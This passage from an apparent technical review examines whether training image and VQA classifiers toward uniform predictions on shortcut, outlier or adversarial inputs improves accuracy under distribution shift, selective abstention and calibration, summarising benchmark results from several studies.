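| Questions | Share of test | Ordinary training | With extra loss | Points added to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 29% | 43.5% | 86.5% | 12.6 |
| Number | 15% | 13.6% | 29.9% | 2.5 |
| Other | 56% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | 41.5% | 57.6% | 16.1 |

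More than three-quarters of the gain came from yes-no questions. The cross-entropy version did about as well on those (87.8%), so a switch from answering "no" to answering "yes" can't fully explain the gain.

Zhu and colleagues' method also raised accuracy on VQA v2 slightly, from 63.5% to 63.7%. But they trained a new copy of the network on VQA v2 for that test, so it doesn't show whether the network in the table lost accuracy on data like its own training set.

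### Pointing the network at the wrong region

The previous best result on VQA-CP, 49.5%, came from SCR, which uses human annotations of the important part of each photograph. SCR penalises the network when the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. A similar method, HINT, trains the network to rank regions by importance as people do. Neither method trains the network to be unsure about shortcut inputs, but researchers judged them by the same test as methods that do.

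Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the annotated regions had to be relevant. They inverted the annotations so that the network learned to rely on irrelevant regions. They also tried random importance scores, and in one version drew new ones on every pass through the data.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
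| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

These are averages of five runs, and the differences between the kinds of region were not statistically significant. Training on relevant regions did change what the network relied on. With HINT, the correlation between the network's ranking of regions and the human ranking rose from 0.01 to 0.10. But accuracy didn't depend on this change. Even after this training, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time with HINT and 20% with SCR.

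Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT and SCR both work by making the network forget some of the answer frequencies it learned. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR, and accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method. On VQA-CP, HINT gained 24 points on yes/no questions and SCR gained 29, while accuracy on "other" questions changed by less than one point. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so anything that weakens the network's bias towards "no" raises the score.

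They then got nearly the same gain without any regions, by also training the network to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which scores each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. At $\lambda=1$, the ordinary loss plus the extra term equals twice what the ordinary loss would be if the correct answer's target were lowered from 1 to 0.5, so the method is similar to label smoothing on intact inputs. Accuracy on VQA-CP was 48.9% with the extra term applied to 1% of the training examples and 48.2% with it applied to all of them.

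This gain is a little surprising because fully minimising the loss would halve every score and leave their order unchanged, so the loss doesn't in itself favour "yes". The gain probably depends on what happens during fine-tuning and when it stops.

### When the test reverses the training frequencies

A network can gain on such a test without looking at the picture. Suppose 80 of every 100 yes/no questions have the answer "no" in training, but only 20 do in the test. The picture points to the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. It therefore adds log-odds of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the answer it points to, while the training frequencies add log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of "no". Because 1.39 is larger than 0.85, an ordinary network answers "no" every time.

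| Network | Answer | Right per 100, training frequencies | Right per 100, reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lean towards "no" | Always "no" | 80 | 20 |
| Has no lean | Follows the picture | 70 | 70 |
| Has learned to suppress "no" | Always "yes" | 20 | 80 |

Suppressing the most common training answer raises the score on the reversed test by 60 points, and the network that doesn't use the picture scores higher than the one that does.

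Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that VQA-CP has this weakness by testing two methods with no practical use. The first uses only the first words of the question and ignores the picture. It counts how often each answer goes with each question type in training, inverts the frequencies, and draws an answer at random according to them. The second trains UpDn normally and rules out its top answer at test time.

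For the last two rows of the table, training also included the loss on random pictures that Zhu and colleagues used, with weights of 5 and 12. The final column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, which have the same frequencies as the training data.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All of VQA-CP | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
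| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| UpDn, top answer ruled out | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| Random-picture loss, weight 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| Random-picture loss, weight 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes–no and number questions. With the random-picture loss at a weight of 12, the network gained 16.6 points of accuracy on VQA-CP but lost 10.5 on the held-out questions. When retrained on VQA v2, it lost only 2.7 points, because "yes" and "no" are about equally common there and the network has little imbalance to reverse. Zhu and colleagues' check on VQA v2 would therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy.

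Their yes–no score is also suspicious because a shifted test shouldn't be easier than an ordinary one. It was 86.5% on VQA-CP, while Teney and colleagues' UpDn scored 77.7% on the yes–no questions of VQA v2, which has no shift.

VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most researchers used the test score to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues found that these choices greatly affected results on yes–no and number questions. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

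Some of the gain may still be real. For models trained and tested only on "other" questions, which are hard to guess correctly, the random-picture loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 2.0 points at the best weight, but lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 2.3 points.

### Controls that would settle it

The most useful control is to test the same trained network on data with the training answer frequencies and on data with those frequencies reversed. Suppressing common answers raises accuracy when the frequencies are reversed and lowers it when they match training, whereas better use of the image should raise accuracy on both, or at least not lower it. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out some training questions for this test and drawing conclusions only from questions in the "other" category.

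VQA v2 offers another check because it pairs photographs that have different correct answers to the same question. A network that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both photographs, so it can't get both right, whichever answer it favours.

It would be informative to compare Zhu and colleagues' method with one that uses a uniform target on the same mismatched pairs. The loss for a uniform target has a minimum that doesn't depend on the training frequencies, so it wouldn't push the network to reverse them. If the yes–no gain were smaller with the uniform target, that would suggest that much of the original gain came from the reversal.

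In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a control in which the main network did not receive the question, so it had no link between question and answer to unlearn. Learned-mixin with its entropy penalty still raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 33.2% to 43.7%. They attribute the gain mainly to penalising the most common training answers.

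They also tested suppression directly by giving each training step a second update that penalised the network's own top answers. Combined with learned-mixin, this raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.7% to 58.1%, slightly above Zhu and colleagues' result, but lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 56.4% to 43.3%.

### What defenders answer

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accept that earlier region-based methods failed Shrestha and colleagues' control, but argue that human annotations can help if training uses them better. One of their four extra losses gives the network a truly uniform target when it sees only the unimportant regions. The others train it to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to give unimportant regions no weight, and to match the human ranking of regions.

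Together, these losses improved accuracy in distribution and under shift, by up to 4.7 points under shift on a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Unlike the gains from HINT and SCR, the improvement disappeared when random regions replaced the human ones. This result supports using the losses together, but it doesn't show that the uniform target helps by itself.

Ying and colleagues also found that a network's uncertainty on unimportant regions predicted its accuracy under shift no better than its in-distribution accuracy did.

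Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual tests understate what region-based methods can do. The networks work from a list of detected objects, and the detector often misses or mislabels the one that matters, so the network can't learn to look at it. Only 26% of the shifted test questions in the paper's main experiments came with all the relevant information.

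When the missing objects were added to the training data and testing was limited to questions with complete information, VisFIS raised accuracy under shift from 62.5% to 68.8% and in-distribution accuracy from 78.8% to 81.4%. Reversed guessing would not have improved both. With uncorrected training data and the full shifted test, the gain was only 0.9 points, so the larger gain shows what the method might achieve with a much better object detector. Nor is the larger gain evidence for the random-picture loss, which uses no annotated regions.

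### Tests without the reversal

Later benchmarks keep a natural training set and test on questions where shortcuts fail. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) tested networks on questions whose answers are rare for their context, such as a blue rose. UpDn got 42.1% of these right. Three methods developed on VQA-CP lowered this to between 30.8% and 35.7%. One of them, learned-mixin, had scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, 12 points above UpDn.

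Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training data for simple rules that combine words in the question with objects in the picture. For example, "what", "sport" and a racket predict "tennis", which is wrong if the question is about a football field in the background. They then tested networks on 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. The random-picture loss did best of the seven methods they tried, raising accuracy on these questions from 33.9% to 34.4% and lowering overall accuracy from 63.5% to 63.3%.

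Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct retest of Zhu and colleagues' method in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. They built nine shifted test sets, each made up of questions whose answers are rare given some cue, such as the question type, a keyword or an object in the picture. The method lowered average accuracy on these sets from 46.8% to 45.6%, and in-distribution accuracy from 65.2% to 64.8%. Accuracy fell from 32.4% to 31.4% even on the set that targets question types, the shortcut the method was designed to remove.

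Whether the method appeared to work depended on which data were used to select the model. It lost 1.2 points on average when the model was selected on ordinary validation data, but gained 0.2 points when the model was selected on the shifted test sets. LXMERT, a network pretrained on a large collection of pictures and text, averaged 53.9% without any special loss when it was selected on ordinary validation data.

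Datasets also differ in more than their question types. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested networks on datasets they had not trained on, and found that the networks relied on the question formats common in their training dataset as well as its answer frequencies.

Recent models can still answer many questions without the picture. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models got 49–60% of 960 multiple-choice questions right without the picture and 57–94% with it. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) found that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without any image.

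How often a model can answer without the picture depends a lot on how people write the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote questions directly from the image to leave few clues in the text, and open-weight models got only 1–9% right without the picture. No one appears to have published a test of the random-picture loss on models of this generation.

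## Does training for doubt on unrelated or adversarial inputs help accuracy?

Training a classifier to be unsure about unrelated or adversarial images changes its accuracy on ordinary test images by about a point or less, but raises it by several points when labelled data are scarce. Under distribution shift, the change in accuracy ranges from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 40 on particular kinds of image damage. These methods use the uniform-target loss or an entropy term, but don't require identifying a shortcut first. Their effect on accuracy seems to depend on what the unrelated or adversarial images share with valid images from new conditions.

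### Outliers made by a second network

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to give uniform predictions on outliers, inputs that belong to none of the known classes, rather than on shortcut inputs. They wanted to improve out-of-distribution detection, and the extra loss term did not lower ordinary accuracy, although they had worried that it might. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% for a network trained on house numbers (SVHN) with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and from 80.1% to 80.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers. They report the best test result for each method, so gains this small are weak evidence of an improvement.

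Detection of unfamiliar images improved much more, but only with suitable outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the house-number network originally rejected 46.3% of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. After training for doubt, it rejected all of them, although its training data included no such scenes. The CIFAR-10 network learned to reject 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%, but the share of scenes it rejected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

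A small example suggested why. The researchers trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane and scattered 100 outliers over a large square around them. The network remained confident about empty areas near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, closer to the clusters, the network became unsure everywhere except at the clusters.

They therefore trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that resemble its training data, to make outliers at the edge of that data. Its objective rewarded images that resembled the training data but left the classifier unsure. With these images, the CIFAR-10 network rejected 39.1% of the scenes, up from 14.0%. Outliers near the training data are therefore useful for detection, but they risk reducing accuracy under shift, because a cow in fog may also lie near the edge of the training data.

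### Outliers collected from the web

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that large collections of real images work well without a generator. They fine-tuned trained networks for ten more passes through the data, adding the uniform-target loss on unrelated photographs with a weight of 0.5. For the CIFAR networks, these photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection from which they first removed the CIFAR images.

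They set a threshold that catches 95% of foreign images and measured the share of familiar images it wrongly flags. That share fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.5% to 28.2% on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The method also worked on text. For a network that sorts questions by type, the false alarm rate fell from 43.5% to 0.8% at a threshold that catches 90% of foreign sentences.

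Hendrycks and colleagues weren't trying to improve accuracy. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, partly because they chose the weight so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible.

One failed attempt relevant to shortcut inputs used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. The classifier in the cow–camel example can get around its training in the same way.

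### Unrelated photographs that contain the shortcut

*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) used the same loss to raise accuracy. The idea is that unrelated photographs can share misleading cues with the training data. For example, a picture of a tractor in a field has grass but no cow. Training the network to be unsure about this picture can reduce its reliance on grass. To that extent, the picture serves as a shortcut input without any editing.

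Their theory describes each image by one strong feature, which stands for the core evidence, and many weaker ones. In the outliers, the strong feature averages zero, while the weaker ones are distributed as in the training data. They work out what happens when an adversary alters every outlier to mislead the classifier, and the classifier then trains towards the uniform target. If the strong feature already has a positive weight, the average gradients are approximately

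$$\text{strong feature: }\tfrac{1}{2}a\qquad\text{each weaker feature: }\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta+a)$$

where $a$ is the size of the adversary's change and $\eta$ measures how pronounced the weaker features are. Both gradients are positive, so training shrinks every weight, including the one on the core evidence. The weaker features lose weight faster, and ordinary training on labelled images has to restore the strong one. All this assumes that the outliers share the misleading features and lack the core evidence.

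The table gives ordinary test accuracy without an adversary, averaged over five runs. Half of each training batch consisted of outliers, so these networks saw half as many labelled images per step as the baseline.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, 2,500 examples | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, 2,500 examples | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% | 24.4% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% | 24.8% | 75.7% |
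| *Simpsons* characters | 70.1% | 94.4% | 27.0% | 76.0% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 72.5% | 95.2% | 26.1% | 76.3% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was seven points with 2,500 labelled examples but less than one with the full dataset, where only the web photographs helped. When labels were scarce, even images of cartoon characters helped, which is hard to explain by shared backgrounds. The uniform target may instead have made memorisation harder. When Lee, Park and colleagues replaced all the training labels with random ones, an ordinary network memorised them, but the training error of a network also trained on outliers stayed high.

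They also measured accuracy on images that an attacker had altered by tiny amounts. Networks trained on such images, an approach called adversarial training, classified 48.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong combination of attacks. Adding outliers to the training raised this to 50.0%, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet it raised accuracy from 48.3% to 53.8%. Resisting an attacker is different from staying accurate when the background changes, so these results don't show whether the method reduces reliance on the background.

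### Steps along the gradient

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, had the network produce its own doubted inputs. Their method, RCAD, changes the pixels of each training image in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\alpha\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$$

Adversarial training takes a small step of this kind and keeps the original label. RCAD takes a step about ten times as large, so that the result no longer resembles the original input, and trains the network to maximise the entropy of its prediction on that result. The idea is that these directions contain many of the accidental patterns the network has learned, and that a large step exaggerates them.

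RCAD's effect depends on the size of the step. A small step leaves the cow recognisable, so training for doubt teaches the network to ignore cows. In the simplified linear problem that Setlur and colleagues analysed, a large enough step moves most examples to a point where the core evidence favours neither class but some of the noise remains, which makes them similar to shortcut inputs. The team tested this with 20 training examples, one true feature and eight noisy ones. Ordinary training reached about 70% test accuracy, and RCAD with a step of 0.7 reached 100%. With a step of 0.01, RCAD made the classifier rely on the noise more than ordinary training did.

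On real images, the gains in ordinary accuracy were consistent but small. These are averages of ten runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 examples | 28.5% | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% | 62.4% | 67.3% |

With a larger network, the gain on the full CIFAR-100 dataset shrank to 0.2 points. Training for full uncertainty may not be necessary. Label smoothing, which keeps some weight on the original class, did about as well as RCAD or better on some datasets when applied to the same distorted images.

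Setlur and colleagues use "spurious" for noise that happens to match the labels in a small training set. More data from the same source would weaken that chance match, but not a consistent link such as the one between cows and grass. Their theory therefore explains better accuracy on new images from that source, but not on images where the shortcut fails.

One RCAD experiment tested accuracy under shift, using CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. RCAD consistently beat ordinary training, by about 25 points on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise and glass blur (the effect of looking through frosted glass). But a variant of adversarial training that keeps the original labels did equally well, so the benefit may come from training on distorted images rather than from learning to be unsure about them.

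### The argument that doubt spreads

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that training for doubt on outliers harms accuracy under shift. They reason that a network can't treat two similar inputs very differently, so if it learns to be unsure about unfamiliar objects, it will also be unsure about familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

Their theorem depends on a measure of how differently a family of classifiers can treat two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers from the family and measure how far apart their predictions are, on average, on shifted images and on outliers. The discrepancy $d$ is the largest amount by which any such pair can disagree more on the shifted images than on the outliers. If $d$ is small, classifiers that agree about the outliers must nearly agree about the shifted images too. With $\mathcal{L}_u$ as the uniform-target loss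 on an outlier, the theorem is

$$\text{loss on shifted images}\;\ge\;C-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_u-\log K}-2d$$

The middle term is zero when the network is completely unsure about every outlier. Training the network to be more unsure about outliers therefore raises the minimum possible loss on shifted images, and the increase is largest when $d$ is small.

The theorem is about cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't establish that accuracy falls. The proof shows that $C$ is at most $1-2/K$ when every image has one certain label, which is 0.8 for ten classes. In the worst case, where the network is completely unsure about all outliers and $d$ is zero, the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.8 on shifted images. A classifier can have a loss of about 0.8 without making any mistakes if it always gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and each of the other nine about 0.06.

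If $d$ is 0.4 or more, the bound is zero or negative, so it rules out nothing. A flexible network may be able to tell noisy cats from unrelated photographs, which can make $d$ large. Zhang and colleagues answer that outliers are so varied that some will closely resemble shifted images, and that these outliers are the most important to detect. But $d$ compares whole collections, so a few close pairs don't make it small. The theorem gives a reason to look for a conflict, but the case that accuracy suffers depends on the measurements.

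### Losses on noisy photographs

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks with the uniform-target loss at a weight of 0.5, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The last column of the table shows the share of foreign images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Classes | Outliers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Foreign images missed |
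|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.2% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | None | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | The other 800 classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

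On CIFAR-10, accuracy under noise fell 15 points with one set of outliers and 7 with the other, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The earlier detection studies checked only ordinary accuracy, so they would have missed this drop. On the 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under noise didn't fall, but detection barely improved.

Lowering the weight reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with a lower starting error, a weight of 0.0005 instead of 0.5 kept about 90% of the improvement in detection. It still raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%, compared with 18.5% at a weight of 0.5.

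In 2025, Li, Lu and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy under shift when they used unrelated photographs. But Qin and colleagues gained about a point with the same loss on scrambled patches.

The damage also varied with the type of corruption and the choice of outliers. These are error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Corruption | No outliers | Shrunken ImageNet | TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
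| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 53.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of 15 types | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

With shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers, glass blur nearly doubled the error and JPEG compression had little extra effect. With TIN-597 as outliers, JPEG compression more than doubled the error. If doubt spread evenly to all unfamiliar inputs, the results for the two outlier sets should be more alike.

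A likely explanation is that the networks recognised the outliers partly by traces of image processing. Shrunken ImageNet has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including dogs, cats and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. The networks therefore learned to be unsure about some dogs and confident about others. Because they still classified ordinary images accurately, they must have distinguished the two collections by something other than the animal. A corruption that imitates that difference would make a CIFAR-10 dog look like an outlier. The ImageNet experiment fits this account, because the known classes and the outliers came from the same collection and accuracy under noise didn't fall. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A direct test would process both collections identically and remove the overlapping classes.

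### Keeping the class probabilities fixed

Their remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning, separates doubt about whether an input is familiar from doubt about its class. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and the probability of a class is its share of the total. Outputs of (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, but the smaller total signals that the network has less evidence. (Technically, the numbers describe a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and a smaller total makes it more spread out.)

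Fine-tuning then combines ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images with two terms on outliers. One spreads the distribution out, and the other penalises any change in the class probabilities from before fine-tuning. If the network already assigned "cow" a probability of 0.9 for an image of a tractor, it can keep that probability as long as its output also marks the tractor as unfamiliar.

On CIFAR-10, with downsized ImageNet images as outliers, this method missed 5.9% of foreign images and classified 88.0% of noisy images correctly, up from 87.4% before fine-tuning. The average error over the 15 corruptions barely changed, from 23.6% to 23.7%. On the 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under noise rose by 0.8 points. The method mostly preserves the network's existing accuracy, and it does so by dropping the uniform target.

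The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. On CIFAR-10, the new method used a learning rate one-twentieth of that used with the uniform-target loss, so its fine-tuning may have changed the network less for that reason alone.

A better-matched test combined the uniform-target loss with the penalty on changed class probabilities. Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images recovered from 72.6% to 87.4%, but the share of foreign images missed rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. (These figures contradict the paper's claim that the combination doesn't improve accuracy substantially.) On this dataset, then, most of the gain in detection and nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from the flatter class probabilities.

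### Which cues do the doubted inputs share with valid ones?

Calling the doubted inputs "close" to valid shifted ones is too vague to predict the effect, because a picture can be close in its background or in its animal. The additive classifier from the cow–camel example makes the difference exact. With two classes and a small logit difference $f$, the uniform-target loss is about $\log 2+f^2/8$. If the background cue $s$ and the outline cue $c$ average zero and are uncorrelated among the doubted inputs, the average loss is about

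$$\log 2+\tfrac{1}{8}\big(w_s^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]+w_c^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\big)$$

The loss therefore penalizes the weight on each cue in proportion to how much that cue varies among the inputs the classifier is trained to doubt. Photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, with the animals painted out, vary only in background, so the loss lowers only the weight on the background, as intended.

If the inputs the classifier is trained to doubt vary equally in both cues, like photographs of horses and llamas on grass and sand, the loss acts as a confidence penalty. On the blurry cow–camel photographs, the classifier still follows the background whenever the cues conflict, however large $\lambda$ is. At $\lambda=1$, its confidence in those cases falls from 0.69 to 0.57, but none of its answers change, and it still gets only 10% right after the shift.

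Training for doubt can reduce accuracy when the doubt inputs are horses and llamas in front of a plain wall, where only the outline varies. In clear photographs, the outline indicates the correct animal 95% of the time. A classifier with ordinary training relies on the outline and is 95% accurate both before and after the shift. If it is also trained toward the uniform target on the plain-wall images, it switches to relying on the background once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15, and its accuracy drops to 90% before the shift and 10% after it.

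A real network can avoid this loss by recognising the wall, just as it can miss the benefit of shortcut inputs by recognising the paint. That may be why ordinary accuracy held up in nearly all of these experiments. But a network that relies on such a signal can lose accuracy when noise or compression produces the same signal in a valid photograph. A developer can check for this before deployment by measuring accuracy as well as confidence on labelled images with the kinds of damage that the outliers might resemble.

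## Can the resulting confidence be used to decide when to abstain?

Confidence is useful for abstaining only if a classifier is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Lowering confidence overall doesn't achieve this, and neither does improving calibration. Label smoothing and the uniform-target loss on unrelated images both make wrong answers harder to distinguish from right ones. In a 2026 test on a language model, a confidence penalty had no benefit for abstention. Abstaining can also widen the accuracy gaps that a shortcut creates.

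### Coverage and selective risk

The usual rule is to answer only when the confidence $\kappa$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those answers. For $n$ inputs, with $e_i=1$ if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i\ge\tau]\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i\ge\tau]}$$

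The table gives an invented example with ten photographs. Training for doubt changes the classifier's confidence but none of its answers.

| Photograph | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Right | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cow on grass | Right | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Camel on sand | Right | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cow on a beach | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Camel on sand | Right | 0.93 | 0.90 |
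| Camel on a lawn | Wrong | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Cow on grass | Right | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Camel on sand | Right | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Cow on a beach | Wrong | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Cow on grass, in fog | Right | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Overall accuracy is 70% before and after training. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the classifier originally answers nine photographs and gets six right, or 67%. After training, it answers six and gets them all right. The drop in coverage from 90% to 60% doesn't fully explain this gain, because only four of the six most confident answers before training were right, which is also 67%. The new confidence is therefore better for deciding when to abstain. But the classifier still labels both cows on beaches "camel", and reporting only the rise from 67% to 100% would make it look as if the predictions had improved.

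A method can also raise accuracy on answered photographs without making the confidence more informative. Dividing all the original logits by 2.2 would leave only the first three photographs above 0.80. All three answers are right, so accuracy would again be 100%, but coverage would be 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.96 and leaving the logits unchanged would have the same effect. Fair comparisons therefore use equal coverage or plot selective risk at every coverage.

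AUROC, used earlier to measure detection of foreign images, is here the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. In the table, the right answer has higher confidence in 13 of the 21 possible pairs before training (an AUROC of 0.62) and in all 21 afterwards (1.0). Dividing the logits by 2.2 would leave AUROC at 0.62.

### Does calibration survive a shift?

A developer usually uses validation data to pick the confidence threshold below which the classifier abstains, for example the lowest one that keeps selective risk (the error rate on the inputs it answers) under 1%. Selective risk may exceed that limit after the data shifts if a given confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy.

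In the toy problem with blurry photographs, a classifier that uses only the background can be perfectly calibrated in training, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%. After the shift, its confidence is still 0.90, but only 10% of its answers are right. A confidence threshold can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones because they all have the same confidence. A classifier that uses only the outline has a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time both before and after the shift. Both classifiers have a calibration error of zero on the training distribution, so we can't use that error to tell which one will fail. For the same reason, the lower calibration error that confidence regularization achieved on ordinary MNLI data doesn't show that its confidence will be reliable after a shift.

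Data from a second place can reveal the difference. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs from one park and 80% of those from another. On an equal mix of the two, the background classifier is right 85% of the time, so a confidence of 0.85 is calibrated on the pooled data but too low for the first park and too high for the second.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, developed this idea. They give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a spurious cue. Their condition is that a prediction of $\alpha$ should mean the same thing in every domain $d$, such as each hospital:

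$$P\big(Y=1\mid f(X)=\alpha,\ D=d\big)=\alpha$$

Wald and colleagues studied a simplified setting with a linear classifier, Gaussian features and unlimited data. They proved that a classifier calibrated in every training domain must give every shortcut feature a weight of zero if there are more than twice as many domains as shortcut features and the domains differ enough from one another. Photographs can contain far more shortcuts than a dataset has domains, and they treat the theorem as motivation for their method, not as a full justification. Training still needs the ordinary loss, because a classifier that assigns every patient the average risk can also be calibrated in every domain.

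Their training method, CLOvE, adds a calibration penalty for each domain. With $a_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty over $m$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i-\kappa_i)(a_j-\kappa_j)\,k(\kappa_i,\kappa_j)$$

where $k$ is larger for examples with similar confidence. The penalty is therefore high when the classifier is consistently overconfident, or consistently underconfident, at some level of confidence. They compared CLOvE with two adjustments that rescale a trained classifier's outputs. One fits the pooled validation data, and the other minimises the error in the worst domain. These are accuracies after ordinary training, averaged over four runs:

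| Test | No adjustment | Pooled adjustment | Worst-domain adjustment | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (FMoW), worst unseen region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17), unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments), accuracy by group | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE did best on all three tests, but not all of the gains show that it removed shortcuts. On CivilComments, the pooled adjustment alone produced 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained. With two classes, this rescaling can move the cut-off between "toxic" and "not toxic" but can't change the cues that the network uses. The FMoW result is stronger evidence that the classifier came to use different cues, because the pooled adjustment added only half a point and CLOvE added 11.5. The Camelyon17 result is less certain, since the unadjusted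 accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs.

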